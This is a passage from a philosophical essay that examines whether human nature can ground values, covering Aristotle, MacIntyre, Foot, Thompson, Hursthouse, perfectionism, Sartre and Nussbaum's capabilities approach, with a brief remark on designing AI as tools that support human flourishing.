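This makes it harder to learn people's values from their behaviour. If two people each hand in a lost wallet, one from honesty and one because of a security camera, their recorded behaviour is the same. Aristotle suggests looking at how people feel about their acts, because someone who abstains from a pleasure is temperate if they are glad to abstain, but not if they mind it. He gives no method for learning how people feel from a distance.

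Aristotle says that virtue lies in a mean between excess and deficiency, but this mean is relative to the person, so averaging what people do would not reveal it. If ten pounds of food is too much and two pounds too little, a trainer will not simply prescribe six, which would be too little for the champion wrestler Milo and too much for a beginner. Finding the right amount takes practical wisdom, the ability to see what a particular situation calls for.

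Habituation can look like conditioning, since other people choose the habits long before the learner can judge them. This did not much trouble Aristotle, who expected lawgivers to make citizens good and mentioned those of Crete and Sparta with approval. But under his conditions for virtuous action, training fails if it leaves people obedient but unable to see for themselves why an act is worth doing.

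### Why nobody can deliver flourishing

For Aristotle, flourishing requires exercising a good character, not just having one, because a person could have a good character and sleep through life. He compares this to the Olympic Games, where the crown goes to those who compete, not to the strongest or most beautiful people present. He says that happiness is "not to be placed among potentialities". Even a promising boy is not happy yet, and people who call him happy do so because of their hopes for him.

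A doctor can cure a patient who lies still, because being cured is a movement with a result that someone else can bring about. Living well has no such result. Other people can provide much of what it requires, including food, schooling, friendship and fair laws, but they cannot do the living for someone. Similarly, if someone gave Maya perfect summaries of a hundred novels, she would know how they ended but would not have read them.

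Aristotle holds that living well is complete at every moment and also that it requires a complete life. These claims are compatible if the first is about what kind of thing living well is and the second is about how much of it a person needs before we call them happy. Similarly, a musician is fully playing from the first bar but has to play for years to have a career.

Based on this account, Ober and Tasioulas recommend building AI systems as "intelligent tools" that help people exercise their capacities at work and in politics. They oppose using such systems to replace valuable human activity wholesale. A system that only satisfied preferences could give people everything they asked for while leaving them little opportunity to exercise those capacities.

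### What moral argument lost

The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre argued in *After Virtue* (1981) that modern moral debate is never resolved because it has kept only part of Aristotle's ethics. The original had three parts: people as they are, people as they could be if they realised their *telos* (their goal), and ethics as the way to get from the first to the second. Aquinas and other medieval thinkers added God's law to this scheme but kept its structure. The Catholic Thing's *Our Incoherent Morals* (2015) summarises MacIntyre's view of moral rules in this scheme as "corrective devices for human nature as we find it".

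Philosophers of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries gave up the idea that human beings have an end, but they kept the moral rules and tried to justify them by appealing to human nature as it is. MacIntyre thought this was bound to fail, because the rules were meant to change people from how they are. The rules had become like a training schedule kept after everyone has forgotten the marathon it was for. A beginner who would rather stay in bed can't find a good reason to run in the rain by looking to her own wishes.

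MacIntyre supported this by describing earlier philosophers' failed attempts to justify morality. Denis Diderot hoped to show that conventional morality serves our desires in the long run. But people's desires conflict, and MacIntyre replied that a rule for deciding which of them to follow or re-educate cannot come from those same desires. David Hume appealed to normal human feeling, but MacIntyre accused him of quietly treating the feelings of comfortable eighteenth-century gentlemen as normal and those of radicals and ascetics as deviant. Immanuel Kant appealed to reason, testing a rule by whether a person could consistently will that everyone follow it. MacIntyre objected that trivial rules would pass this test, such as always eating mussels on Mondays in March.

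The argument about desires applies to the behavioural view, which doesn't settle whether Maya's pull towards the phone or her wish to be a reader should prevail. If someone answered that the wish should prevail because it is a wish about what to want, MacIntyre would ask what gives such wishes their authority.

MacIntyre's history is less convincing as an account of morality as a whole. A rule against murder protects the victim, and it would have a point even if no murderer could become a better person. The scheme fits temperance and courage, which are largely about the agent's own character, much better than it fits rules against harming others. Even if Diderot, Hume and Kant did fail, their failure doesn't prove that human beings have an end. According to Philosophy Now, MacIntyre himself saw the choice as one between Aristotle and Friedrich Nietzsche, who concluded that people who had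 given up the old view of human nature should also give up the values that depended on it.

*After Virtue* also needs the second part of the scheme to be fairly definite, since people need an end to move towards. *Practical Reason and Teleology*, an otherwise sympathetic essay, argues that MacIntyre's main weakness is his failure to adequately answer those who doubt that human beings share a single end. A nun, a trade-union organiser and a mathematician could all reason well over a complete life, but the habits that would make someone good at one of these lives might make them miserable in another.

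## Can a human life be judged by the standards of its kind?

A nun and a trade-union organiser may share no goal, but they could still be judged by the same standard. Two oaks can grow into very different shapes, but weak roots are bad in both. In the second half of the twentieth century, Elizabeth Anscombe, Philippa Foot and other philosophers, now usually called neo-Aristotelians, used comparisons like this to revive Aristotle's ethics. They began with how people describe plants and animals, and argued that calling a man unjust has the same logical structure as calling an oak's roots weak.

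### "The domestic cat has four legs"

Foot's student Michael Thompson worked out what such descriptions mean. Nature documentaries and field guides rely on sentences like "the domestic cat has four legs", which he calls natural-historical judgments. This one is true even though some cats have three legs, so it isn't a claim about every cat. It isn't a claim about most cats either. If accidents and disease left most cats with three legs, vets would conclude that many cats had lost a leg, not that the cat is a three-legged animal.

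In *Apprehending Human Form* (2004), Thompson imagines a biologist who discovers a new jellyfish, the umbrella jelly. She writes that its egg develops into a polyp, that the polyp develops into a medusa, the adult form, and that the adult lays hundreds of eggs. If every adult laid 500 eggs and the population stayed the same size, her account of what "the egg" does would be false of 99.8 per cent of eggs, because on average only one in 500 would reach adulthood. It would still be a good account. Real biologists write this way too. In *Are life forms real?* (2024), Lockhart and Lott quote two experts on the monarch butterfly who write that all monarchs go through five larval stages, and also that studies have found that over 90 per cent die as eggs or larvae.

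Natural-historical judgments also combine differently from statistics. If 60 per cent of a town's residents own a car and 60 per cent own a bicycle, it does not follow that most own both, since as few as 20 per cent might. But if the cat has four legs and the cat has two eyes, then the cat has four legs and two eyes. Someone who kept combining true judgments like these would end up describing a cat with every tooth and no scars, which may never have existed. Thompson accepts this because he thinks such judgments express an understanding of how a kind of creature lives rather than summarise its members.

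He calls what they describe a life form, the characteristic way of living of a kind of organism. He also makes a more ambitious claim, that nobody can recognise anything as alive without some idea of its life form. Lockhart and Lott set out his argument in three steps:

1. To see something as alive, we have to see it as doing something that living things do, such as eating, growing or reproducing.
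2. The physics and chemistry of what is happening do not determine which of these it is doing. When an amoeba divides, it reproduces, but when a cell in a horse divides, the horse is only maintaining itself.
3. So to see something as alive, we have to see it as a member of some life form.

If this is right, people who describe living things already rely on the idea of a kind before they evaluate anything.

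### From a description to a defect

When Thompson's biologist sees her first umbrella jelly, she takes it for a badly deformed cross jelly, a species she already knows. Its tentacles are too short and it has too many mouths, and she suspects pollution. Then she finds similar animals all over the reef, and on another reef many miles away that no pollutant could reach. She decides they are a new species. The first animal has not changed, but she no longer considers it deformed, apart perhaps from a few broken tentacles.

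Once she knows the species well, she can reason as follows:

1. The umbrella jelly has 144 tentacles.
2. This animal is an umbrella jelly.
3. It has only 143 tentacles.
4. So it is defective in lacking a tentacle.

The conclusion concerns only its tentacles. In *Function and Goodness in the Work of Philippa Foot*, Land (2019) applies the same reasoning to a three-legged rabbit and concludes that "Fluffy is a bad bunny". That is harsher than the argument warrants, since Fluffy may be excellent in every respect except her legs.

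The judgment also doesn't depend on what anyone wants from the animal. Thompson points out that a Japanese black pine could be badly deformed for its kind and still win a prize at a bonsai exhibition. Similarly, clipping Mill's pollards may suit the gardener without being good for the trees.

Foot adds that only some departures from the description are defects. A blue tit without the blue patch on its head can feed and breed as well as any other, so it is merely unusual. A peacock without a bright tail will have trouble attracting a mate, so it is defective. Foot's test is whether the feature has a function in the animal's life. In plants and animals, she ties function to self-maintenance and reproduction.

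But a feature can be useful without being naturally good in Foot's sense. Land discusses a deer that escapes predators by camouflage, although deer characteristically escape by running. The camouflage keeps the deer alive, but not in the way characteristic of deer, so Land thinks Foot has to treat its contribution as an accident. Many people would say that a deer that predators can't catch is doing well. To disagree, Foot needs a description of how deer live that is more than a list of whatever keeps them alive.

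### Foot's step to ethics

In *Natural Goodness* (2001), Foot extends this pattern of judgment to the human will. Wolves hunt in packs, so a wolf that eats from the kill without joining the hunt is defective. Human beings depend on one another even more, and they could hardly live together if nobody kept promises or respected other people. Foot concludes that someone who doesn't care about promises, like the wolf that doesn't join the hunt, lacks something their kind needs.

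However, Foot thinks people differ from other animals in how they pursue good things. An animal goes for a good thing that it sees, such as food, but "human beings go for what they see as good". A person can ask whether to eat the food, whom it belongs to and whether someone else needs it more. Ethics evaluates how well people respond to such reasons, and Foot holds that vices are defects of the will. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philippa Foot* (2018, revised 2026) explains that this is why we blame people for cruelty, which comes from their own will, but not for poor eyesight, which is usually bad luck.

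Foot's treatment of childlessness shows how far she moves from biology. She says that being unable to reproduce is a defect in a human being, but choosing not to have children is not a defective choice, "because human good is not the same as plant or animal good". Unlike an oak that produces no acorns, a person may have good reasons to remain childless or celibate.

Foot also discusses a farm boy from the Sudetenland who refused to join the SS, knowing that the Nazis would execute him. In a letter to his family, he wrote that he would rather die than stain his conscience. He failed to survive or reproduce, and it is hard to argue that he served his own interests. Foot maintains that he chose rationally, and that any theory of rationality that implies otherwise is wrong.

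In 1972 she had argued that a man who rejects morality "can be convicted of villainy but not of inconsistency", because moral considerations give reasons only to people who care about them. By 2001 she thought that reasoning well includes responding to what human beings need, whether or not one cares. However, her argument about the farm boy starts from the conviction that he acted well, so it will not persuade someone who thinks he threw his life away.

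### Hursthouse's four ends

Rosalind Hursthouse's *On Virtue Ethics* (1999) gives a more detailed account of how we evaluate living things. We judge a plant by whether its parts and processes serve two ends, its own survival and the continuation of its species. If an animal can feel, we also consider a third end, whether it is free from pain and able to enjoy itself in the ways characteristic of its kind. With social animals we add a fourth, the good functioning of the group. The lazy wolf fails on this fourth count even if it is healthy, fertile and content.

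Hursthouse proposes testing character traits in the same way. Honesty and generosity pass fairly easily, since they help groups function and people tend to enjoy living among those who have them. A virtue need not serve every end on every occasion. A soldier's courage may get him killed while protecting his group, just as a bee's sting may kill the bee while protecting the hive.

The ability to reason changes what counts as characteristic of a species. A male polar bear leaves his mate to raise the cubs, and nobody thinks worse of him, because that is how polar bears live. A man who abandons his children cannot excuse himself by saying that men have often done so, because he can consider whether he should. For Hursthouse, what is characteristic of human beings is to live in a rational way, meaning any way that they can rightly see as good. She accepts that many people do not live like this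 and are to that extent defective.

Most of the difficulty now lies in the word "rightly". The four ends can rule out some candidate virtues, because it is hard to see how a trait that made people ill, miserable and unable to cooperate could be good for them. But when the ends conflict, as they do for a woman deciding whether to leave a demanding job that benefits her whole town, Hursthouse has no formula for ranking them. The woman has to consider all four ends and work out for herself what she has most reason to do.

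### Neither a survey nor a branch of biology

Natural goodness is distinct from the behavioural view. Suppose that nearly everyone in a society keeps slaves, defends the practice and would choose it again. A complete record of their choices and opinions would show that they value slavery. Foot could accept that record and still hold that these people are defective in justice, because her standard is how human beings live when their reason is sound, and most people might fall short of it. In the same way, an accurate count of the tentacles on umbrella jellies from a polluted reef would not show how many a healthy one has.

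Thompson argues that human beings have some knowledge of their own life form that does not come from observing it, so a zoologist is not the obvious person to consult about it. He agrees that doctors and dentists learn about the human form by observation, much as a biologist learns about jellyfish. But a native English speaker knows that "the cats is hungry" is wrong without surveying other speakers, and Thompson thinks people know in a similarly internal way that a promise gives them a reason to act.

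In *Three Degrees of Natural Goodness*, Thompson separates three claims that he thinks Foot's critics confuse. The first is that there could be a species whose members reason well only if they act on some considerations regardless of what they already want. The second is that humans are such a species. The third is that these considerations include justice, benevolence and prudence. Callicles, a character in Plato's *Gorgias* who thinks conventional justice restrains the strong, could accept the first two claims but not the third. Thompson allows that Callicles might be right about Martians, since their life form could have no place for justice.

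The framework therefore does not show that justice is a virtue. Thompson admits that confidence in justice must at some level be "groundless", and says that the human tendency to treat justice as a reason is part of what makes it one. This weakens the comparison with jellyfish, because two biologists who disagree about the number of tentacles can examine more jellyfish, whereas Foot and Callicles both claim to know the human form from the inside.

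### Virtues as perfected powers

Hacker-Wright (2020), in *Virtues as Perfections of Human Powers*, objects that many readers still treat Foot's ethics as an empirical study of human nature, although she insists that the human good is unlike any other. He proposes instead to connect the human good with nature through our powers of reason, will and desire. Virtues are the perfections of these powers, where "perfection" means completion, not flawlessness. A toddler can feel fear, for example, but she is as likely to fear a vacuum cleaner as a busy road. A courageous adult has developed the same power, so she fears what is actually dangerous and can still act when something matters more than the danger.

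Hacker-Wright's account is the closest of the neo-Aristotelian accounts to the developmental view. Thompson holds that never developing practical reason would be a defect in a human being, just as being born blind is a defect in a cat, but this judgment compares the individual with a description of the kind. On Hacker-Wright's account, something in the individual is also incomplete. The toddler already has the power of fear, and this fact about her makes courage relevant to her good before she wants to be brave.

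The account is also selective about which potentialities count. A man who hates music could perhaps learn to love it, but his will and desires may be in good order without it. But if Maya, the would-be reader who mostly scrolls, judges that reading is better and picks up her phone anyway, her desires are not following her reason. A virtue such as temperance would correct that kind of incompleteness. If she thought carefully and decided that she preferred her phone, the account would give her much less reason to change. Humans lived without books for most of their history, so reading can hardly be a requirement of the human form.

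Hacker-Wright's account depends on a controversial metaphysics. He defends it with recent work on Aristotelian essentialism, but many philosophers of biology deny that species have essences. He also needs human powers to have a proper direction, because otherwise practised cruelty would perfect the will as much as kindness does. A defender could say that the will is by nature a power to pursue what is good, so cruelty misuses it just as squinting at the sun misuses the eyes. But this assumes something very close to what a sceptic about natural purposes would want him to prove.

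### Is the biology out of date?

William FitzPatrick argued in *Teleology and the Norms of Nature* (2000) that evolved traits ultimately serve the replication of genes, not the flourishing of the organism. Male elephant seals, for example, are enormous and aggressive because large, aggressive males father more pups. They injure one another in fights and sometimes crush pups. If functions come from natural selection, a trait can perform its function well and still be bad for the animal and its group.

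Micah Lott replied in *Have Elephant Seals Refuted Aristotle?* (2012), and he and Lockhart later clarified the reply by separating the question of how hearts came to exist from the question of what a heart does in an animal's life. William Harvey answered the second question in the seventeenth century when he said that the heart pumps blood, and he would have been right whether hearts came from God or from natural selection. Foot is answering the same kind of question when she assigns a function to a trait. Philosophers of biology disagree about whether a trait's evolutionary history determines its function, so the neo-Aristotelians are not ignoring a settled result.

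The distinction rescues Foot's concept of function. By her standard, though, an aggressive bull is still a good elephant seal if its aggression plays a part in how elephant seals reproduce. She can accept this because nobody expects seals to be just, but human cases are harder.

Lewens (2020), in *Species Natures*, raises a different problem. If neither statistics nor evolutionary history determines what is true of a life form, it is unclear what does. He grants that people may have to think in terms of life forms to describe organisms at all, but suggests that they project these forms onto nature. He also draws on psychological research into "folk essentialism", people's tendency to attribute hidden natures to living things. That tendency could explain why claims about life forms seem obviously true, even if no life forms exist.

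Lockhart and Lott respond partly by looking at how biologists work. They picked a recent article from the journal *Cell*, more or less at random, about a protein network beneath the membrane of pig red blood cells. The article describes what the network does and which parts play which roles. Lockhart and Lott argue that if a disease deformed the network in 99 per cent of domestic pigs, the researchers would have no reason to retract their article. So judgments about life forms belong to biological research as well as to nature documentaries.

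This is good evidence that biologists use such judgments, but Lewens can accept it, because on his view biologists have to use them. To refute him, the neo-Aristotelians need to explain what makes the judgments true. Organisational theories of function offer one promising answer. On these theories, a part has a function because it helps to maintain the organism that in turn maintains the part. The heart, for example, pumps the blood that keeps it alive. Lockhart and Lott credit the philosopher Parisa Moosavi with noticing how close these theories are to Foot's.

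An organisational theory might also help with the plant whose cuttings grow tall in a valley and short on a mountain. "It grows tall in valleys and short on mountains" can itself be a natural-historical judgment, so a botanist doesn't have to choose one height as the real one, and a short plant on a mountain is not defective. But if people become generous in good times and selfish in hard times, the parallel judgment would excuse selfishness whenever times are hard. Appealing to self-maintenance does not settle whether hard times should excuse selfishness, because Foot denies that the human good consists in surviving and reproducing.

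### Traits that are typical and harmful

Suppose that historians found hostility to strangers in every human society, and that it had often helped groups to survive. "Human beings distrust outsiders" would then seem as legitimate a description of the species as "wolves hunt in packs", and a person who welcomed strangers would seem defective. The philosopher Elijah Millgram accuses Foot's followers of avoiding such conclusions by describing human nature too favourably, which he calls the Pollyanna Problem. Alasdair MacIntyre made the related point that people who break their promises could persist indefinitely as a minority within the species.

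Foot could have replied with an argument she made in the 1970s, that virtues correct tendencies common among human beings. People need courage because they are prone to fear, and they need justice because they usually care less about other people's rights than about their own. On this view, one would expect a virtue to correct widespread hostility to strangers, and the fact that the hostility is widespread does not count in its favour.

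This answers the objection, but only because something other than typicality now distinguishes the tendencies people should correct from the capacities they should develop. For Foot, that is practical reason. Theorists could then fall into wishful thinking, classifying every attractive trait as part of the human form and every ugly one as a failure of it. *Aristotelian Naturalism vs. Mutants, Aliens, and the Great Red Dragon* (Woodcock, 2018) cites Richard Kim's warning that neo-Aristotelians can avoid this only if they keep testing their picture of human beings against observation.

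Woodcock also raises a problem about how a species' standards can change. Meerkats give alarm calls when they see predators, and a meerkat that never did so would be defective. But some ancestor must have been the first to call, before calling was part of how its species lived. It seems wrong to call this animal defective for having a trait that later became a mark of a good meerkat. The neo-Aristotelian can revise the description of the life form to include the new trait, and Woodcock agrees that this works. But he thinks it means that people partly create the standard rather than just discover it.

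The puzzle matters to the developmental view because if we judge members of a kind by how that kind already lives, we might condemn the first signs of improvement. In the human case, Foot has a better answer than revising the description afterwards. The first person to object to slavery in a slave-owning society differed from the neighbours by reasoning better, not by being a mutant, and by Foot's standard that person was a good human being at the time.

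### Woodcock's dilemma

In an earlier paper, *Philippa Foot's Virtue Ethics Has an Achilles' Heel* (2006), Woodcock argued that neo-Aristotelians face a dilemma. If they base their standard on a scientific account of human nature, they may have to endorse whatever promotes survival and reproduction, including some repugnant behaviour. If they build moral judgments into their account of human nature, the conclusions are acceptable, but nature no longer supports those conclusions. Jay Odenbaugh made a similar argument in 2017, assuming that if moral properties are natural, scientists must be able to study them.

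Moosavi, in *Neo-Aristotelian naturalism as ethical naturalism*, rejects that assumption. She thinks naturalism in ethics is the claim that moral facts are no stranger than other facts about the world, and it need not include a claim about how people discover them. If the goodness of deep roots in an oak is an ordinary natural fact, and justice is good in a human being in the same sense, then the goodness of justice is a natural fact too, even if no experiment could reveal that justice is a virtue. People might have to learn this by living a human life and reflecting on it.

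Her reply shows that the second option is less bad than Woodcock supposed, because a fact can belong to nature without belonging to science. But he can still ask what the appeal to nature adds. If we have to know that slavery is unjust before we can describe the human form correctly, the description cannot be our reason for thinking slavery unjust. John McDowell, who is broadly sympathetic to Aristotle, also questioned whether a creature that can reason should care what its kind needs.

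Recent defenders have tried to answer these objections. Eckert (2025) attributes many of them to critics misreading Foot and Thompson as offering a crude naturalism that ignores modern biology and the role of reason. That is a fair answer to anyone who thinks Foot equated goodness with having offspring, but Woodcock's second option does not depend on that mistake. Jordan's *The Metaethics of Virtue Ethics* (2026), which its publisher describes as the first book-length account of the philosophical framework behind this revival, includes a defence of that framework's answer to whether people have reason to be moral.

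In *Being and Becoming Good*, Jeffrey (2026) revises the theory in response to feminist philosophers and philosophers of disability, for whom talk of "defective" human beings has an ugly history. She argues that there is no single ideal of human goodness for everyone to aim at. The nun and the trade-union organiser could then both be good human beings, and so could a deaf woman whose life is full of friendship and work. But Jeffrey still needs a way to tell harmless differences, like the blue tit's missing patch, from defects, like an oak's weak roots. Knowing how common a character trait is, or how it evolved, doesn't settle which of the two it is.

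## Which human potentialities are worth realising?

Anyone who holds the developmental view faces a problem like Jeffrey's, called the selection problem. People can become kind, learned and brave, but they can also become cruel, servile or skilled at picking locks. A complete list of what people could become would include all of these, so nobody could use it to work out what people should become.

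The English philosopher Bernard Williams objected to Aristotle in *Morality* (1972) that lighting fires, having sex in every season, damaging the environment and killing things for fun are as distinctively human as reasoning. An Aristotelian could answer that these are all uses of something more basic, such as intelligence, but Williams thought the basic capacities were no more reliably good. To be kind on purpose, a person has to understand that others have feelings, but a torturer also needs this understanding, which a cat playing with a mouse probably lacks.

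The problem is harder than separating good capacities from bad ones, because the patience Maya would need for a long novel would also help her forge a will.

### Hurka's search for an essence

A perfectionist in the broad sense described by the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2021) may simply list objective goods, such as knowledge and the achievement of difficult goals. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2007) points out that they still have to explain why some things belong on the list and others don't. Thomas Hurka's *Perfectionism* (1993) explains this by arguing that certain properties make us human, and that the good life develops them to a high degree.

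Hurka looks for the essential properties of humans, meaning those that a being could not lack and still be human. He rejects looking for distinctive properties instead, for reasons like Williams's. Lighting fires is not essential, since a person who never lights one is still human. But some essential properties, such as being identical to oneself, belong to pebbles as well as people, so Hurka keeps only those that depend on being alive.

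He thinks this leaves a body that functions in certain ways and two kinds of rationality. People exercise theoretical rationality when they base their beliefs on evidence, and practical rationality when they make plans and carry them out. Someone who developed all three would be physically fit, know a great deal and achieve difficult things.

Hurka's test excludes fire-lighting but not cruelty. A poisoner who spends years on an ingenious plot exercises practical rationality to a high degree, and Hurka denies that a person's own perfection has to include treating others well. He can still condemn the poisoner, because he thinks everyone should promote the development of all human beings, and the poisoner ends the development of his victims. This position is consistent, but it implies that the plot made the poisoner's own life better in one respect, which many people will find hard to accept.

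If everyone's development counts, perfectionists also have to decide how to add it up. Suppose a music school can raise one gifted pianist from 8 to 9 on a ten-point scale of skill, or raise three beginners from 1 to 2. If every point counts equally, the school should teach the beginners. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some perfectionists hold that a gain matters more the higher the level it starts from. If the value of a level is its square, the pianist's gain is worth 81 − 64 = 17 and the beginners' gains are worth 3 × (4 − 1) = 9, so the school should teach the pianist. On an extreme view associated with Nietzsche, the development of ordinary people has no weight. Facts about the human essence don't settle which of these views is right.

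### Choosing a nature to fit the answer

In *Essence and Perfection* (1999), the philosopher Philip Kitcher argued that Hurka's method fails whichever way he applies it. If perfectionists identify the human essence by purely factual tests, they may select properties that are not worth developing. For example, if descent defines the species, having human ancestors is essential to being human, but it isn't something anyone can develop. Rationality might even fail these tests, given Hull's point that people who lack a typical capacity are still human. But if perfectionists discard ancestry because it isn't worth developing, they are selecting properties by a prior judgement of value rather than by facts about human nature.

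Byron (2000), in *Virtue and the Reductivist Challenge*, read this as an attack on objective theories of ethics in general, but added that they could survive even if Hurka's did not. That seems right, since someone who only lists objective goods makes no claim about essences.

Some perfectionists reply that their theory is justified by its results, because a single principle explains why things as different as knowledge and achievement are good for people. Von Kriegstein (2024), in *Perfection and Success*, objects that the theory gives a plausible list of goods only because its defenders consult such a list while working out the details. If they are willing to change their account of human nature until it yields the goods they already believe in, the match is guaranteed and so is not evidence for the theory. He cites a related point from Dorsey's *Three Arguments for Perfectionism* (2010),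 that we would never revise our considered judgements about well-being to fit an account of human capacities, however convincing.

Von Kriegstein adds that perfectionism has trouble even with perfectionists' favourite examples, such as knowledge. Suppose two detectives exercise their rationality equally well, one using genuine evidence and the other using planted evidence, but only the first knows who did it. If the exercise of capacities is all that matters, knowing the truth is no better than reasoning well to a false conclusion. A perfectionist can accept this, but then the theory no longer explains what most people value about knowledge.

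In *Problems for Perfectionism*, Bradford (2016) defends the theory but identifies a "deep problem": perfectionists have no satisfying explanation of why developing the human essence is valuable. She replies that every theory of well-being faces the same puzzle of how to justify its basic claim. This reply is fair but incomplete, because many people would want an argument that developing their essence is good for them, while few need one to accept that agony is bad for them.

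### The wolf who asks why

John McDowell invented a rational wolf to show that a question would remain even if someone found a description of human nature that nobody disputed. Deligiorgi (2019) recounts the example in *Moral Natural Norms*. An ordinary wolf joins the hunt on impulse, but McDowell's wolf has acquired language and reason, so he can step back from the impulse. He considers idling through the hunt and taking his share of the prey anyway, and he asks, "Why should I pull my weight?" We could truthfully tell him that wolves need to cooperate to hunt well, but he can accept that and still ask why it should matter to him.

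Foot held that although human beings can ask what reason they have to act, there is still a natural history of how they achieve their good. Deligiorgi replies that a natural history can give content to the idea of a good human life without giving anyone grounds for acting. We might warn a wolf who skips the hunt that the pack will stop feeding him, but that would give him a reason to join in only if the others were likely to notice his absence.

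McDowell thought that a good upbringing gives people a "second nature" that lets them see another person's need as a reason to help. In his view, they don't have to derive that reason from facts about their species, and they shouldn't expect to find an argument that would convince someone with no moral upbringing. This is a plausible account of how decent people think, but to decide which potentialities are worth realising, we would then have to decide which upbringings are good. Children whose parents teach them to despise outsiders also acquire a second nature, and they may not see outsiders' suffering as a reason to help.

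Christine Korsgaard, a philosopher in the tradition of Kant, drew a different lesson from reflection. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she thinks people cannot act without taking a stand on whether their desires give them reasons. The wolf can reject hunting, but he would have to use reason to reject reasoning. Korsgaard has therefore found a capacity that matters to how people live whether or not they value it. Having this capacity doesn't settle how they should use it, because the poisoner also decides which of his desires to act on. She argues further that anyone who values anything is committed to valuing humanity in every person. If that argument works, it rules out the poisoning, but it doesn't rely on anything peculiar to human biology.

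### Sartre's denial that there is a nature to realise

The French philosopher Jean-Paul Sartre thought it was a mistake to look for the right description of human nature. In *Existentialism Is a Humanism* (1946), he contrasts human beings with a paper knife. A craftsman knows what a paper knife is for before he makes one, so its essence comes before its existence. Sartre believed that no God had designed human beings, so they have no purpose given in advance. They exist first and make themselves into something by what they do.

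During the war, one of Sartre's students asked him whether to join the Free French or stay with his mother, who lived only for her son. Sartre told the student that he was free and had to choose. Telling him that courage and family loyalty are both virtues, as an Aristotelian might, would not have helped him much in choosing between them.

Sartre also denied that unrealised potentialities count in anyone's favour. He had little patience with people who say they would have written great books if they'd had the time, and he held that Proust's genius consists in the works Proust wrote. He would have regarded Maya as someone who made herself a scroller over 80 evenings, not as a reader whose gifts have yet to emerge. But he would also have said that her record does not determine what she does tomorrow, and that she would be deceiving herself if she used it as an excuse.

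Sartre is partly right, since a person can spend a lifetime using talk of potential as an excuse. But he exaggerates how much people choose. He accepted that everyone shares a human condition, which includes having to work, live among others and die. People also depend on years of care and teaching before they can make any serious choice, and by then other people have done much to shape what they care about.

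Sartre, too, thought one human capacity, freedom, especially worth exercising. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy includes him among the thinkers who named freedom of the will as the mark of being human. He criticised people who conceal their freedom from themselves, and he thought honest people would want freedom for its own sake. He therefore needed a reason for choosing this capacity over others.

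### Nussbaum's evaluative answer

The American philosopher Martha Nussbaum accepts that people have to choose which human potentialities are worth realising. Her concept of human nature is openly evaluative, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes her view that we must decide which beings are fully human "on the basis of our very own ethical judgment". She doesn't claim to derive values from biology, so she can leave cruelty off her list even though the capacity for it is as real as the capacity for friendship. She excludes it because ethical reflection doesn't support it.

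Nussbaum lists ten central capabilities: life; bodily health; bodily integrity; the use of the senses, imagination and thought; emotional attachment; practical reason; affiliation with other people; concern for other species; play; and control over one's political and material surroundings. She regards the list as open to revision.

Nussbaum calls a real opportunity to do or be something a capability, and actually doing or being it a functioning. Someone who is fasting and someone who is starving both go without food, but only the person who is fasting could eat. Nussbaum thinks governments should secure the capabilities and generally let adults decide whether to use them. She makes an exception for children, who may have to attend school because otherwise they may never acquire the capabilities at all. Aristotle would have found this too modest, since he thought a capacity that is never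 used has missed its purpose. Nussbaum generally leaves the choice to adults because she wants people with very different ideas of a good life to be able to accept her list of capabilities.

Nussbaum also divides capabilities into kinds that correspond roughly to Aristotle's degrees of potentiality. Tom, who has never studied Greek, has only a basic capability to speak it. Sara has learned Greek, so she has an internal capability. If her government banned the language, she would keep that skill but lose her combined capability, which also requires suitable circumstances. Maya plainly has an internal capability to read, but it is less clear whether she has a combined one when her phone is beside her with a feed optimised to hold her attention. Nussbaum's distinction helps us ask the right question, but it doesn't settle how strong a distraction must be before it takes away a real opportunity.

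### Does the list need human nature?

Woodcock asked what the concept of human nature adds to Foot's theory once ethical judgement has selected which potentialities are worth realising. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises much the same question about Nussbaum's theory.

Nussbaum's method is reflective equilibrium, the political philosopher John Rawls's name for adjusting general principles and judgements about particular cases until they fit together. Someone using it may revise a principle that has an unacceptable result, or a judgement that conflicts with a well-supported principle. No claim is the foundation for all the others, so it is not a fault in itself that the claims support one another, though it would be if facts about human beings could never change anyone's mind.

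Factual discoveries can change people's views about what someone needs to develop fully. Many hearing educators once regarded sign language as crude gesturing, and schools for deaf children often forbade it. In 1960 the linguist William Stokoe published an analysis showing that American signers were using a structured language. Anyone who had thought deaf children needed speech to develop fully now had reason to think they needed language, which they could acquire by signing. However, everyone in that dispute already believed that language was worth having, so Stokoe's discovery only changed views about how deaf children could realise that potentiality. The example therefore only partly answers Dorsey's doubt.

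The charge of circularity is therefore a weaker objection to Nussbaum than to the perfectionists von Kriegstein criticises. They cite their plausible list of goods as evidence for a theory of human nature, whereas she admits that she used ethical judgement to make hers. But this leaves her with little to offer someone like Callicles, who doesn't share the judgements she begins with.

Nussbaum's theory sets three thresholds. A being with human parents who falls below the lowest, such as a child born without most of its brain, does not count as living a human life at all. The higher thresholds mark a fully human life and a good one. The philosopher Shane Glackin, as reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, objects that such a norm for the whole species disrespects the right of deaf communities to set the standards for their own forms of life.

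Nussbaum could answer that someone who jokes, argues and organises a strike in sign language has the capabilities that matter. But her list includes the senses, and somebody has to decide whether that means hearing. For a long time hearing people made most such decisions about deaf children, and their considered judgements were consistent with one another but wrong about signing. That is a good reason to include deaf people's judgements in the reflection, though not to treat every community's judgements as final. A community might teach its girls that they need no education, and Nussbaum designed her list partly to let people criticise such customs.

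### What research on flourishing adds

Researchers in the Global Flourishing Study, led by Tyler VanderWeele and Byron Johnson, set out to survey the same people every year for five years to learn what is associated with a good life in many countries. The first results, published in 2025, came from more than 200,000 people in 22 countries and territories. The study's index has two questions each on happiness, health, meaning, character, relationships and financial security, and people answer all 12 on a scale from 0 to 10.

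Indonesia had the highest average and Japan the lowest, so flourishing in this sense doesn't simply follow national wealth. Across all the countries together, scores were fairly flat from 18 to 49 and then rose, but in Poland and Tanzania they fell with age. Laukkonen and colleagues cite the study as evidence of common patterns, such as the importance of social connection, and of trade-offs that depend on context.

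A single survey round cannot establish causes. People who are doing well may remember their childhoods more kindly, and people in Japan may be more reluctant than people in Indonesia to give themselves a 9. Later rounds can help establish the order of events, but they won't solve the selection problem, because the researchers had to decide what counted as flourishing before they wrote the questions. For example, one character question asks people how far they always act to promote good, and a cruel official who is sure he is righteous could answer 10.

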